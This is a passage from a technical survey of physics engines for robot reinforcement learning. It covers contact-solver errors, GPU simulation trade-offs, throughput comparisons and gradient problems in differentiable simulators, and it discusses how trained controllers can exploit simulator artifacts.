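A second experiment compared 22 recorded landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, with simulations in Drake and MuJoCo. The simulations used the recorded motor torques, and the comparison covered 50 ms around the impact. Both engines predicted the vertical speed of the pelvis well. The weighted error in position and velocity was 30 for MuJoCo and 38 for Drake. However, only MuJoCo's robot model included the rods that close the loops in Cassie's legs.

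When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robots twisted more than the real one. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the real soles resisted twisting, while the simulated contact points could not.

A wide range of stiffness and damping values fitted the landings about equally well, and stiffness hardly affected the results in MuJoCo. The paper concludes that users do not need to identify contact parameters precisely. That is reasonable for predicting a landing, but it does not cover training, where a controller can press a foot down for much longer than 50 ms. The contact's stiffness then affects how much energy the foot can store and return.

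Toyota Research Institute, which plays a leading part in developing Drake, one of the engines compared, provided some of the study's funding. Drake's contact solver has changed since the study, so the results may not apply to the current version. Acosta and colleagues left Isaac Gym out because users could not adjust its contact softness at the time, and its predictions of the cube tosses were poor.

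### Contact solvers in the same program

Comparisons of whole engines cannot easily separate the effects of the contact solver from those of collision detection and integration. Le Lidec and colleagues therefore rewrote the main contact solvers in one program, with the same collision detection and robot dynamics for each. Their results describe the methods rather than the engines' exact implementations. For example, their version of Drake's solver used a simpler rule for choosing the size of each update. Le Lidec and colleagues also have ties to Pinocchio and HPP-FCL, the two open-source libraries the program uses.

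Each solver could make up to 10,000 passes per step, compared with defaults of 10 in Bullet and 20 in ODE. The contact-by-contact methods still failed on the stack of two cubes described earlier. Its mass ratio of a million to one is far beyond that of an ordinary robot, but a solver limited to ten passes can fail at a ratio of only 100 to one.

With RaiSim's method, the spurious friction forces that stretch a resting cube continued while the cube slid. When the cube sticks, these forces do not affect its motion, so a controller cannot use them to gain speed. If the reward penalizes contact force, however, the controller could still increase its reward by finding a posture in which the solver produces smaller spurious forces.

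The team then simulated Solo-12 walking with each solver. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of solver barely affected the robot's speed. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robot's speed soon differed between solvers. More feet slid, and the convex relaxation and RaiSim's method depart from the exact laws when feet slide. Projected Gauss–Seidel sometimes reached its iteration limit before it found the right forces.

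Solo-12's controller planned its movements from a model of the robot and did not learn by trial and error. Its goal was to walk at a set speed, and it had no way to learn to exploit solver errors to go faster. The agreement on flat ground shows that ordinary walking can avoid the worst solver errors, but training may produce a gait that differs from ordinary walking.

### Why an accurate engine can still be exploited

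These studies mostly average errors over motions that were not optimized to produce them, whereas training favors any error that raises the return. Suppose engine A adds 1 mJ of energy every time a foot lands, while engine B is exact except at one unusual landing angle, where it adds 2 J. If ordinary walking produces that angle once in 10,000 landings, B adds an average of 0.2 mJ per landing and looks five times as accurate as A. But a controller that learns to land at that angle five times per second gains 10 W from B, compared with 5 mW from A.

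If e(s) is the energy that an engine wrongly adds in state s, then

benchmark error = average of |e(s)| over the test motions
largest exploitable error = maximum of e(s) over the states a controller can reach

The average error can be small even when the largest error is not. The average also treats energy gains and losses alike, although a controller usually benefits more from gains. Erez and colleagues note that game engines often add artificial damping to remain stable, so the poor consistency of PhysX and Havok does not by itself mean that a controller can gain more energy from their errors.

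Simulation settings may matter more than the choice of engine. In two earlier examples, MuJoCo's time constant changed how often it threw the can, and the rotor inertia in *SKooP* determined whether controllers from Isaac Gym failed in MuJoCo. A comparison that names only the engine therefore omits much of what determines whether a controller can exploit it.

### No count of exploits across engines

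No published study appears to have trained the same agent in several engines and counted the exploits it learned. *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) compares the engines' popularity and the features useful for training. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* notes that earlier engine comparisons used isolated scenes, and its own experiments did not involve training controllers.

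Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) ran the closest study, *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* They chose five standard tasks with versions in different engines, mainly MuJoCo, Bullet and ODE. For each combination of task, engine and learning algorithm, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed, then tested every agent in the other versions of its task.

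On one task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, agents trained in MuJoCo with the algorithm TD3 averaged 199 points out of 200 in MuJoCo and 112 in Bullet. Those trained in Bullet averaged 182 in Bullet but only 2 in MuJoCo. Bullet's version of the task may simply have been easier, since agents trained in MuJoCo with another algorithm, DDPG, scored 17 in MuJoCo and 105 in Bullet. The study used existing versions of each task, which may have differed in motor strength, time step or other details. The low score in MuJoCo is therefore weak evidence that the agents trained in Bullet had learned to exploit it, especially as the task does not depend on contact with the ground.

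Newer work has similar limits. *UniLab* (2026) transfers controllers in both directions between a version of MuJoCo and another engine, MotrixSim, without retraining. Its training rewards are designed separately for each engine, so it compares how much each controller's performance changes rather than total rewards. Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Isaac with a training method for smoother walking, and joint acceleration fell by 2.2 percent, which was not statistically significant. They did not look for exploits.

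*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) reports exploits, but it varies the objects instead of the engine. A simulated robot arm learned to move hinged and sliding parts whose physical properties came from different automatic methods. The study concludes that agents can complete such tasks by exploiting simulator artifacts even when the objects behave implausibly.

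To count exploits, a study would need to use the same robot, motor limits, command rate and reward in each engine, then check how many controllers lost their advantage in a more numerically accurate simulation.

### The likeliest exploit in each engine

Without such a study, any judgment about what a controller would learn in a particular engine is partly inference. The best-supported judgment is that a controller in MuJoCo is most likely to learn to make the robot slide through rapid, light foot contacts, as the Open Ant's controllers did. The exact cause of that sliding is uncertain.

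In Bullet, the most likely exploit is a robot launching itself with forces from within its own body, when its limbs overlap or strong motors move light links. This is an inference from the PyBullet users' reports of flying robots, none of which traced the forces.

ODE's most obvious fault is that joints separate or jump away from their limits. This may be hard to exploit, because a robot that comes apart usually performs worse. The extra grip that ODE's faster solver allows along the diagonals would probably be easier to exploit. The grip changes smoothly with direction, so training could gradually increase the advantage by turning the robot's pushes toward a diagonal. No published experiment has shown a controller doing this.

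The most likely exploit in PhysX is to press two bodies together and use the speed at which the engine separates them. The tests with the can and the cubes showed that PhysX can launch objects this way, but it is an inference that a controller would learn to do it on purpose.

The evidence on Havok is the weakest. Erez and colleagues left it out of their grasp test because they found no reliable way to read its joint angles, and none of the later comparisons described here tested it. In 2015 Havok ignored gyroscopic forces, so a controller could have relied on thrown objects not wobbling.

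## What GPU-parallel engines give up for speed

The engine comparisons so far mostly ran one simulation at a time on ordinary processors. Robot learning now often uses graphics processors (GPUs), which can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. Engineers call each copy, together with its ground and objects, a world or an environment.

In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which a robot hand learned to turn a cube. OpenAI had used 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs for 30 hours, while Isaac Gym reached similar performance on one GPU in about an hour. But running simulations on GPUs also encourages engineers to simplify the physics, which increases several of the errors described earlier.

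### Five economies and the errors they enlarge

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists four settings that determine which artifacts a controller can find during training: the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of the constraints. GPU engines create pressure to compromise on the first three for speed, and they add limits on memory and numerical precision.

A GPU works fastest when it repeats the same operations on data of the same size. Many engines therefore reserve space for a fixed number of contacts before the simulation starts. *Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU solver that records its sequence of operations once and replays it at every step, which works only if no array changes size. If a robot touches the ground at more points than an engine has reserved space for, the engine has to leave some contacts out, and those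 contacts exert no force.

Solver iterations take a lot of time because all worlds must wait for the slowest one. Suppose most worlds need 4 iterations, but one in 1,000 needs 50. Among 4,096 worlds, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one needs 50 in a given step. Kamino saves work by letting finished worlds stop early, but the step still lasts as long as the slowest world takes. A limit of 10 iterations shortens the step but leaves inaccurate forces in about four worlds at every step. A forerunner of Isaac Gym, described in *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), used the fewest solver iterations that kept its experiments stable. A stable simulation can still have the wrong forces, as the earlier example of a heavy block on a light one showed.

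Simple shapes speed up collision detection. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained four-legged robots with collision shapes only on the feet, shanks, knees and base, so the thighs could pass through an obstacle without any contact force.

Most GPUs calculate much faster in single precision (about seven decimal digits) than in double precision (about sixteen). A square grid of 4,096 robots spaced 4 m apart is about 250 m wide. At 200 m from the origin, neighboring single-precision numbers are 0.015 mm apart. With a contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m, an error of that size changes the force by 0.8 N, which matters little to most robots. Rounding does more harm when the solver must balance forces on bodies with very different masses. It can also lead to overcautious safeguards, such as the threshold behind PhysX's false contacts, 2⁻²³,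 which is the gap between 1 and the next single-precision number.

Larger time steps save the most computation, because halving the number of steps nearly halves the work. *QuestSim* (2022), which animates human figures from headset data, ran Isaac Gym at 36 steps per second because that was the largest time step that stayed stable. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.8 cm in one time step at that rate. Contact delays, joint drift and the lift of sliding contacts all grow with the time step.

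### Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab

Isaac Gym runs PhysX with the temporal Gauss–Seidel (TGS) solver. An ordinary Gauss–Seidel solver makes all its passes on one set of equations for the whole time step. TGS divides the step into smaller substeps and makes one pass for each, updating the contact and joint errors to include the motion so far before the next pass. Makoviychuk and colleagues report that this converges much faster with almost the same computation per pass.

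With a step of 1/120 s and four passes, each pass of PhysX's TGS solver covers about 2 ms. But PhysX detects collisions only once per step, so the contact points and normals can be up to 8 ms out of date. A fingertip moving at 1 m/s travels 8 mm in that time. TGS therefore reduces the error from an unfinished solve, but not the error from missed or outdated contacts.

Isaac Gym's example tasks use time steps from 5 ms for the four-legged ANYmal to 17 ms for an arm stacking cubes. The engine also merges contacts within a set distance of each other into one friction constraint. If it merged all the contacts under a foot, the foot would lose most of its resistance to twisting.

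Isaac Gym puts all the robots into one large scene and filters out contacts between robots in different environments. According to *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), an undocumented bug made the simulator register collisions between separate environments. A robot could then be pushed by a robot from another environment.

Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, uses PhysX 5, which can handle concave objects without replacing them with convex pieces. Researchers have been slow to switch. Among the robot-hand papers that Abuelsamen surveyed, nine from 2025 used Isaac Gym and three used Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim. For the part of 2026 the survey covers, two used Isaac Gym and four used Isaac Lab or Isaac Sim.

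Some recent studies use shorter time steps. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained 4,096 simulated Unitree Go1 robots in Isaac Lab with a 2 ms step. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* used the same step for one of its four robots.

### Brax and its four kinds of physics

*Brax* (2021) introduced an engine written in JAX, a library that compiles Python code for GPUs and similar chips. On a single chip, the engine simulated Ant, a simple four-legged robot, at millions of steps per second. Brax's README lists four interchangeable simulation methods, called pipelines.

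The spring pipeline uses simple impulse-based methods, like those in many video games, and holds the links together with damped springs. The time step limits how stiff these springs can be. A 0.1 kg foot simulated at a 5 ms step needs a spring stiffness below 16,000 N/m by the stability formula given earlier, even without damping. A 100 N load then pulls the joint more than 6 mm apart.

The positional pipeline first moves the bodies while ignoring joints and contacts, then shifts them to close the joints and remove overlaps. Such methods calculate each body's velocity by dividing its total movement by the time step. In the simplest version, shifting a foot 1 cm out of the floor in a 5 ms step gives it a speed of 2 m/s. More refined versions correct this speed in an extra pass.

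Brax's generalized pipeline uses joint coordinates and methods similar to MuJoCo's. The last option is MJX, a rewrite of MuJoCo in JAX. When Brax's developers announced MJX, they called it more or less strictly better than the generalized pipeline, which they planned to retire.

A benchmark score can depend on the choice of pipeline, because "Brax Ant" can be run with any of these approximations. *SPO* (2024), a paper on a learning algorithm, used the spring pipeline and warned that results from different pipelines are not comparable.

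Early versions of Brax also lacked features that roboticists needed. *Barkour* (2023), an agility test for four-legged robots, had to add physics randomization and its own collision shapes. Since version 0.13.0, Brax's developers have actively maintained only its training code, and they now direct users to MJX or MuJoCo Warp for physics.

### MJX, MuJoCo Playground and MuJoCo Warp

JAX requires array sizes to be fixed in advance, so the time MJX spends on contacts depends on how many could occur, not how many do. A robot with 20 collision shapes has 190 pairs of shapes that could touch, even if only its feet ever reach the floor.

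Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, built a collection of training tasks on MJX. To keep them fast, they set limits by hand on the number of contact points and shape pairs for individual tasks. Abuelsamen notes that all the limits printed in the paper are for walking tasks. A limit that suits walking may be too low for a robot that has fallen on its knees, hands and trunk, which happens often early in training. A controller could learn to touch the ground at many points so that the engine drops some of the contacts, although no published experiment appears to have shown this.

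Google DeepMind and NVIDIA developed MuJoCo Warp, a newer GPU version of MuJoCo. It keeps MuJoCo's soft contacts, with the same solref and solimp settings. As of Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey, it lacked the projected Gauss–Seidel solver and the no-slip pass, so users had to reduce creep in other ways.

Tsounis and colleagues compared MuJoCo Warp, which uses single precision, with ordinary MuJoCo running on a CPU in double precision. They applied random motor torques to DR Legs, a two-legged robot with closed loops in its legs, so that it fell. The largest overlap at each moment had a median of 0.76 mm in single precision and 0.75 mm in double. For Olaf, a humanoid robot character, the median was 8 cm in MuJoCo Warp and 5 cm in ordinary MuJoCo, compared with 0.3 mm in Kamino. The deep overlaps also occurred in double precision, so rounding was probably not their main cause.

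### Genesis and Newton

Genesis combines a rigid-body solver with solvers for soft bodies, liquids and loose materials such as sand. Claims of very high speeds for Genesis circulate online, but Abuelsamen found no throughput figure in the project's README to support them.

Newton is an open-source GPU engine that lets users choose among several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp, Kamino and XPBD, which uses a position-based method. Tsounis and colleagues, who developed Kamino, compared all three. They measured speed on BDX, a small two-legged robot, and accuracy in simple tests with known answers.

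| Newton solver | Steps per second, BDX | Box pushed until it slides | Box dropped on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Warp | 6.1 million | Sticks too long at default settings | Sinks in, more so if the top box is heavy |
| XPBD | 580,000 | Starts sliding too early | Depends on the masses, even with 200 iterations |
| Kamino | 240,000 | Close to the exact solution | Close to the exact solution |

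Softening the contacts in MuJoCo Warp made the pushed box travel the right distance, but also made it sink visibly into the ground. It also wobbled as it slid, because the model lacks a correction that stops sliding from lifting a contact.

The solvers also differed in how well they conserved energy. A four-bar linkage swinging without friction should keep its energy. At 1,000 steps per second, the simulated linkage lost some energy in Kamino and the most in XPBD, but gained energy in MuJoCo Warp at two of the three stiffness settings. The middle setting produced the largest gain, which Tsounis and colleagues attribute to resonance. A controller for a robot with closed loops could learn to move its joints at the frequency that produces this gain.

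MuJoCo Warp requires users to choose which body forms the root of the robot and where to cut its closed loops. DR Legs walked when the pelvis was the root, but fell under the same commands when the left foot was the root.

Isaac Lab can now run either PhysX or, through Newton, MuJoCo Warp, so two experiments described as using Isaac Lab may have different contact models and therefore different contact errors.

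### Why throughput figures do not compare

Throughput is the total number of steps an engine completes per second across all worlds. Abuelsamen points out that four well-known figures measure different things. The table includes ManiSkill3, a collection of robot tasks that runs on PhysX, and Orbit, an early version of Isaac Lab.

| System | Steps or frames per second | What the figure includes | Hardware | Worlds |
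|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, Shadow Hand | 150,000 | Physics, observations and rewards | One A100 | 16,384 |
| Isaac Lab, robot hand on an arm | Over 900,000 | The whole training loop | Eight RTX Pro 6000s | 16,384 |
| ManiSkill3 | Up to 30,000 or more | Physics and camera images, without rewards | One RTX 4090 | Not stated |
| Orbit | 125,000 | Physics only | One RTX 3090 | Not stated |

Even the meaning of "step" varies. In Isaac Gym's figure, a step is one command to the hand, which lasts two physics steps in the standard task and six in the version that copies OpenAI's experiment. At the same physics speed, the second version would therefore run a third as many steps per second. The total of 150,000 steps per second is only about nine commands per second for each hand, so each hand moved at roughly 15 percent of real speed.

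An engine that computes steps faster may also need shorter ones, so that each step covers less simulated time. On BDX, MuJoCo Warp completed about 25 times as many steps per second as Kamino. But on a mechanical Iron Man figure with 13 closed loops, MuJoCo Warp needed 0.2 ms steps, while Kamino stayed stable with 5 ms steps, which are 25 times as long.

Throughput also depends on the number of worlds, and the size of the effect varies by scene. *Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026) introduces an engine built on Newton and MuJoCo Warp. Going from 1 world to 64 raised throughput 39-fold for a robot arm but only 13-fold for pouring water. Speed can also change as a controller learns. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes*, simulation time differed by a factor of two between the first minutes of training and the end.

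Speeds are also hard to compare across engines. One widely cited table gives each system's best result over a range of world counts, so the systems may not have run the same number of worlds. Comparisons between tasks within MuJoCo Playground have a similar problem. A hand turning a cube trains about six times more slowly than a gripper pushing a block, but the two tasks use different time steps, solver iterations and contact limits.

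### Settings that papers leave out

Of the fifteen simulators in Abuelsamen's survey, only two have papers that report a penetration depth, and both papers are mainly about contact accuracy. The two depths come from different loads and scenes, so they cannot be used to rank the engines. Neither comes from a fingertip pressing on a grasped object, which is the case that matters most for a robot hand.

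None of the engine papers states a default time step, although three give the step used in a particular experiment. The solver's iteration count is available for only four engines. According to Abuelsamen, *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's framework, gives neither the time step nor the iteration count for any task.

Of the 47 controller-training papers that name a simulator that runs many worlds on a GPU, 19 do not report how many worlds they used. That count may be too high, because the survey data do not distinguish values missing from a paper from values that the survey failed to extract. Some projects also publish the settings in their code.

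Exploits are harder to find when a paper omits the time step or iteration count. Researchers who rerun its controller with more accurate numerics cannot tell how much of any change in behavior comes from the better numerics.

### More search or more accuracy

Faster simulation exposes a controller to rare errors more often. Suppose a controller's random movements trigger an artifact once in ten million commands. Simulating one robot in real time at 60 commands per second would produce the artifact about every 46 hours. At 150,000 commands per second, it would appear about every 67 seconds, and training could then reinforce the movement that caused it.

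CPU simulation can allow about as much search as GPU simulation if it runs long enough. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents first found a way to run away forever. After the team blocked that, the agents found errors in the physics, as Dharna and colleagues recount.

A faster simulator doesn't give a controller more opportunities to find errors if researchers stop training after the same number of steps. Makoviychuk and colleagues trained an animated humanoid on 39 million samples in six minutes, while an earlier PyBullet implementation needed 30 hours for a similar number. QuestSim instead used the speed to train for 14 billion steps.

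Researchers can instead use the extra speed to improve accuracy. In MuJoCo Playground's breakdown, updating the controller takes most of the training time, and physics takes only a few percent. If physics takes 5 percent, running four times as many physics steps makes training 15 percent longer. The increase is larger for tasks with many contacts, where physics takes a larger share of the time.

Some examples suggest that training with shorter steps is practical. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained with their 2 ms step in about three hours on one RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. Alloy now uses a default step of 1.25 ms in scenes with robots. In its pre-release version, a four-legged robot learned to walk with 95 percent success in about four minutes on one GPU, but Gupta and Rohilla don't state the step used in that run.

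Shorter time steps don't restore a missing collision shape or a contact beyond the fixed limit, and they don't stop a soft grip from creeping. It may be better to use some of the extra speed for more detailed shapes, larger contact limits or checks for faulty worlds. Gupta and Rohilla warn that "a learning algorithm will happily exploit a broken world." Alloy therefore checks every world for deep penetration, excessive speed, energy jumps and full contact buffers, among other faults. It resets and freezes the worst cases while the others continue.

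Zakka and colleagues also value speed because designers often have to revise a reward after seeing what a controller has learned, and shorter training lets them do this more often. Checking the controller between revisions can also reveal exploits, if someone looks at the motion as well as the return.

### What controllers learned under different contact rules

No published study appears to have varied only the number of solver iterations or the time step in a GPU engine and counted the exploits that controllers learned. The experiments described earlier, which retrained controllers with coarser time steps, measured reward and smoothness instead.

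*Midas* (2022) tests more directly how contact rules affect learning. It introduces a simulator that prevents solids from overlapping, and compares controllers trained there with controllers trained in Bullet on inserting a peg into a hole. In many of the successful attempts in Bullet, the peg visibly overlapped the sides of the hole. Of the plotted peg positions, 95 percent of those from the controller trained in Bullet lay outside the region the peg could reach without overlap, while all of those from the controller trained in Midas lay inside it.

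The controller trained in Bullet therefore learned insertions that solid parts would not allow. This fits the warning in *Physical AI* that soft contact can let a part slide into place where a real one would jam. But after the same amount of training, the controller trained in Midas earned more reward and succeeded more often, so tolerating overlap did not make the task easier to learn. The developers were testing their own simulator, and the result may depend on Bullet's settings.

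Changing the engine can make little difference. Tsounis and colleagues trained a controller for the BDX robot in Kamino. It performed about as well as earlier controllers trained in PhysX, and it worked on the real robot. BDX has no closed kinematic loops, and the controller was rewarded for following a commanded motion rather than for moving as fast as possible, so there was less to gain from contact errors.

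Direct evidence of exploits in Isaac Gym and its successor, Isaac Lab, is limited. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* adds two penalties in Isaac Gym to discourage controllers from exploiting the simulator's physics. The penalties show that exploitation was considered a practical risk, but they do not identify a particular numerical error. In Isaac Lab, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz saw earlier controllers drive joints to their limits for a single time step, and added a large penalty to prevent it. A controller could briefly hit these limits to gain speed from the engine's correction, but this could also be a side effect of fast leg movements.

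No published study appears to have traced a controller's total reward to an error in one of Brax's pipelines. Running the same controller in the spring and positional pipelines would be an easy first check, since they share a programming interface.

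## Misleading gradients at contact in differentiable simulators

Brax, MJX and several other simulators are differentiable, meaning they can calculate how their output would change if their inputs, such as the motor commands, changed slightly. Training can then follow the gradient, the list of derivatives of the return with respect to each of the controller's parameters. This can be much faster than trying random changes, but contact often makes the gradient wrong or useless. Some remedies also add artifacts that a controller can exploit.

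### Training by differentiating the simulation

Let s be the robot's state, a the motor command and θ the controller's parameters. Each step computes a new state Φ(s, a) from the old state and the command. If θ changes slightly, the effect on the state builds up from step to step:

ds⁺/dθ = (∂Φ/∂s) · ds/dθ + (∂Φ/∂a) · da/dθ

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier commands, and the second adds the effect of the latest one. In practice the program usually works backward, from the rewards to the commands. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computing time of this backward pass doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but that the program has to store or recompute the simulated states.

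Sampling-based methods such as PPO learn from the returns of randomly varied commands and need no derivatives of the physics. *DiffTaichi* (Hu, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which controllers trained 10 to 10,000 times faster with simulator gradients than with such methods.

Long simulations cause problems even without contact, because the first term compounds at every step. Over 200 steps, a small change that grows by 5 percent per step becomes about 17,000 times larger, while one that shrinks by 5 percent per step almost disappears.

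### A bouncing ball with the wrong sign

Suppose a ball starts 1 m above the floor and moves down at 1 m/s without gravity. It bounces without losing speed, and the simulation stops after 2 s, when the ball is back at 1 m. If the ball starts 1 mm higher, it lands 1 ms later and has 1 ms less to rise, so it ends 1 mm lower. The derivative of the final height with respect to the starting height is therefore −1.

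Now suppose an engine with a 10 ms step reverses the ball's velocity at the end of the first step in which the ball reaches the floor. If this happens after k of n steps, the final height is

x_final = x_start − k h v + (n − k) h v

where h is the time step and v the speed. Differentiating this program treats k as fixed, which gives +1. Hu and colleagues found that the sign stays wrong however small the step is.

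The simulated heights are still nearly right. As the starting height rises by 10 mm, the final height first rises by 10 mm, then drops by 20 mm when the bounce moves to the next time step. The net fall of 10 mm is correct. A graph of the final height is a sawtooth that slopes up along each tooth but down overall. Halving the time step makes the teeth smaller but doesn't change their slope. A program that followed this gradient to make the ball end higher would keep raising the starting height, and the ball would end lower and lower.

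The derivative of +1 is correct for the program that ran, so moving the starting position by a hundredth of a millimeter will usually confirm it. Shu and colleagues distinguish this derivative from the derivative of the equations the program approximates. The same distinction applies when a contact solver stops early. An engine can differentiate either the ten passes the solver made or the exact solution it was approaching, and the two derivatives can disagree even when the forces are nearly right.

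Hu and colleagues corrected the sign by computing the time of impact within the step. If the ball starts the step at height x, it lands after time x/v and rises for the rest of the step. It ends at height hv − x, whose derivative with respect to x is −1. The correction hardly changed the simulated motion, but it greatly improved the training of simulated robots. A controller trained with the correction also worked in a simulator without it.

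Friction can cause the same kind of error. Stewart and Anitescu showed in *Optimal control of systems with discontinuous differential equations* (2010) that when a force changes abruptly, as Coulomb friction does, differentiating a simulation can give errors that do not shrink with the time step. For a simpler example, suppose a box moves from a conveyor belt running at 2 m/s to one running at 1 m/s and immediately takes on the new speed. Starting the box 1 mm farther ahead moves its final position by only 0.5 mm, because the box spends less time on the fast belt. Differentiating a fixed-step simulation gives a derivative of 1 instead of 0.5 at any step size. Stewart and Anitescu avoid this error by smoothing the change and using steps that are short compared with the smoothed region.

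Soft contacts spread the impact over time, so shorter steps do help. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) simulates throwing simple shapes onto a plane in MJX. With stiff contacts and a 2 ms step, the derivative of the final position with respect to the throwing speed fluctuated wildly. Their modified engine, DiffMJX, adjusts the step size to the estimated error, much as CENIC does. For a bouncing cube, it reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. They also had to smooth parts of MJX's collision detection, where abrupt switches between cases spoiled the derivatives for boxes, cylinders and capsules.

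### Jumps that averaging misses

Training often adds random noise to the commands and maximizes the average return. Averaging smooths out jumps in the return, but an average of derivatives can omit their effect entirely.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point if it throws a ball over a wall and 0 if it doesn't. The intended speed is exactly the speed needed, but noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m/s varies each throw, so half succeed. Raising the intended speed increases the average score at a rate of 1/(√(2π) σ), or about 4 points per m/s. But a tiny change in speed almost never changes a throw's result, so the derivative of each throw's score is zero. The average of these derivatives is also zero, and because they are all identical, the estimate looks perfectly reliable. A sampling-based estimate multiplies each score by that throw's noise, divides by σ² and averages the results. Over many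 throws, it gives the correct value of about 4.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the average derivative correct in principle. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.001 m/s, the derivative is 1,000 inside that range and zero outside. About one throw in 250 falls inside it. A batch of 100 throws misses the ramp 67 percent of the time and gives a gradient of zero. A batch with one throw on the ramp gives a gradient of 10, which is 2.5 times the true average. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, call this empirical bias, because a finite batch looks consistent but is far from the true average. They show that friction and collisions near the edges of objects cause it.

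Stiff contacts cause a related problem, because their derivatives are large wherever the bodies touch. Shifting a mass m against a contact of stiffness k changes its velocity after one time step h by hk/m per meter of shift. For 1 kg, 50,000 N/m and a 2 ms step, a 1 mm shift changes the velocity by 0.1 m/s. Small differences between simulated runs then produce very different gradients. The variance of a sampling-based gradient estimate depends on the size of the returns, the amount of noise and the number of commands, but not on these derivatives.

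Suh and colleagues tested this with one block pushing another toward a target. Simulator gradients worked better than sampling at a contact stiffness of 10, but worse at 1,000. In a simple tennis task, a paddle with 21 adjustable parameters had to bounce balls to a target. Although the engine computed the time of impact, the paddle trained with simulator gradients still missed many balls. Computing the time of impact corrects the timing of a hit, but the total reward still changes abruptly when the ball passes the edge of the paddle.

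### Mixing the two estimates

Suh and colleagues combined the derivative-based gradient g₁ with the sampling-based gradient g₀:

g = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₀

If the only aim is low variance, the best weight is α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), where V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the two estimates. With V₀ = 4 and V₁ = 1, α is 0.8. But V₁ can look small because the samples missed a jump. The method therefore also measures the distance B between the two estimates and requires

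ε + αB ≤ γ

where ε is the uncertainty of the sampling-based estimate and γ is an error limit set by the user. If B is 10 and γ − ε is 2, α can be at most 0.2. If ε exceeds γ, the method uses sampling alone. In the tennis task, the mixture succeeded and learned slightly faster than sampling.

The limit γ is hard to choose. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and needed values from 0.005 to 100 million for different tasks. With small batches, the original method often ignored the simulator's derivatives even where they were accurate. Their replacement compares the variation in the returns to the variation in the derivatives. If the returns differ widely while the derivatives hardly differ, the samples have probably missed a jump, and the new method falls back on sampling.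 It worked with the same setting for all the tasks.

Onoda and colleagues also questioned whether missed jumps are the main problem in robot training. They trained Ant and the one-legged robot Hopper with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than in earlier work. Suh's safeguard did no better than weighting by variance alone. Calculating a separate variance-based weight for each time step and motor worked best. On Hopper, simulator gradients alone did worse than sampling alone. High variance therefore seems to do more harm than bias in these walking and hopping tasks, though bias clearly matters in the tennis and friction tasks.

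An accurate gradient doesn't prevent a controller from exploiting simulator errors. Onoda and colleagues call an estimate unbiased if, on average, it equals the gradient of the simulated return. If an artifact raises that return, an unbiased estimate includes the artifact's contribution.

### Contact forces at a distance

Before two bodies touch, the contact force between them is zero and small movements don't change it. Paulus and colleagues give the example of a billiard shot meant to push a black ball to a target with the white ball. If the white ball misses, the black ball stays where it is, and the derivative can't be used to correct the aim. Sometimes no numerical method can help because the correct derivative is zero. Shu and colleagues point out that this happens when a ball falls onto a table and comes to rest, since it ends in the same place whatever height it fell from.

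One remedy is to let the contact force begin before the bodies touch. A simulator by Schwarke and colleagues, which Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, used to train a humanoid, multiplies each contact impulse by

1 / (1 + exp(−κd))

Here d is the penetration depth, which is negative when the bodies are apart, and κ sets how sharply the contact switches on. If d is in meters, a foot 1 cm above the floor receives 38 percent of the full impulse when κ is 50 and 5 percent when κ is 300.

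The smoother contact gives better gradients, but it also lets the floor support a foot that isn't touching it. When Paulus and colleagues added forces at a distance to a simulated four-legged robot, it hovered as if on soft foam. A controller could learn to push off early or skim over the ground without touching it, so its return would depend on a force that real ground doesn't supply.

Aditya and colleagues measured how well controllers trained with smoothed contact transfer to MuJoCo. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 to run, jump, fight and dance, using the same method at three values of κ. They then ran each controller five times in MuJoCo.

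| κ | Falls in MuJoCo | Extra foot penetration in training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 of 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 of 20 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 of 20 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

The controllers trained on the smoothest contact clearly depended on it, but this doesn't prove that they exploited it. They may have learned to balance on a floor that behaved differently from MuJoCo's. Proving exploitation would also require showing that the smooth contact raised their training return above what hard contact allows.

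Smoothing can also vary during training or with the situation. Suh and colleagues suggest starting with smooth contact and making it more realistic as training continues, which would force a controller to give up motions that need the extra force that smoothing adds. In *Adaptive Barrier Smoothing for First-Order Policy Gradient with Contact Dynamics*, Zhang, Jin and Wang propose a contact model with adaptive softening, because their theory predicts that hard contact makes gradient variance explode.

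### Softening only the derivative

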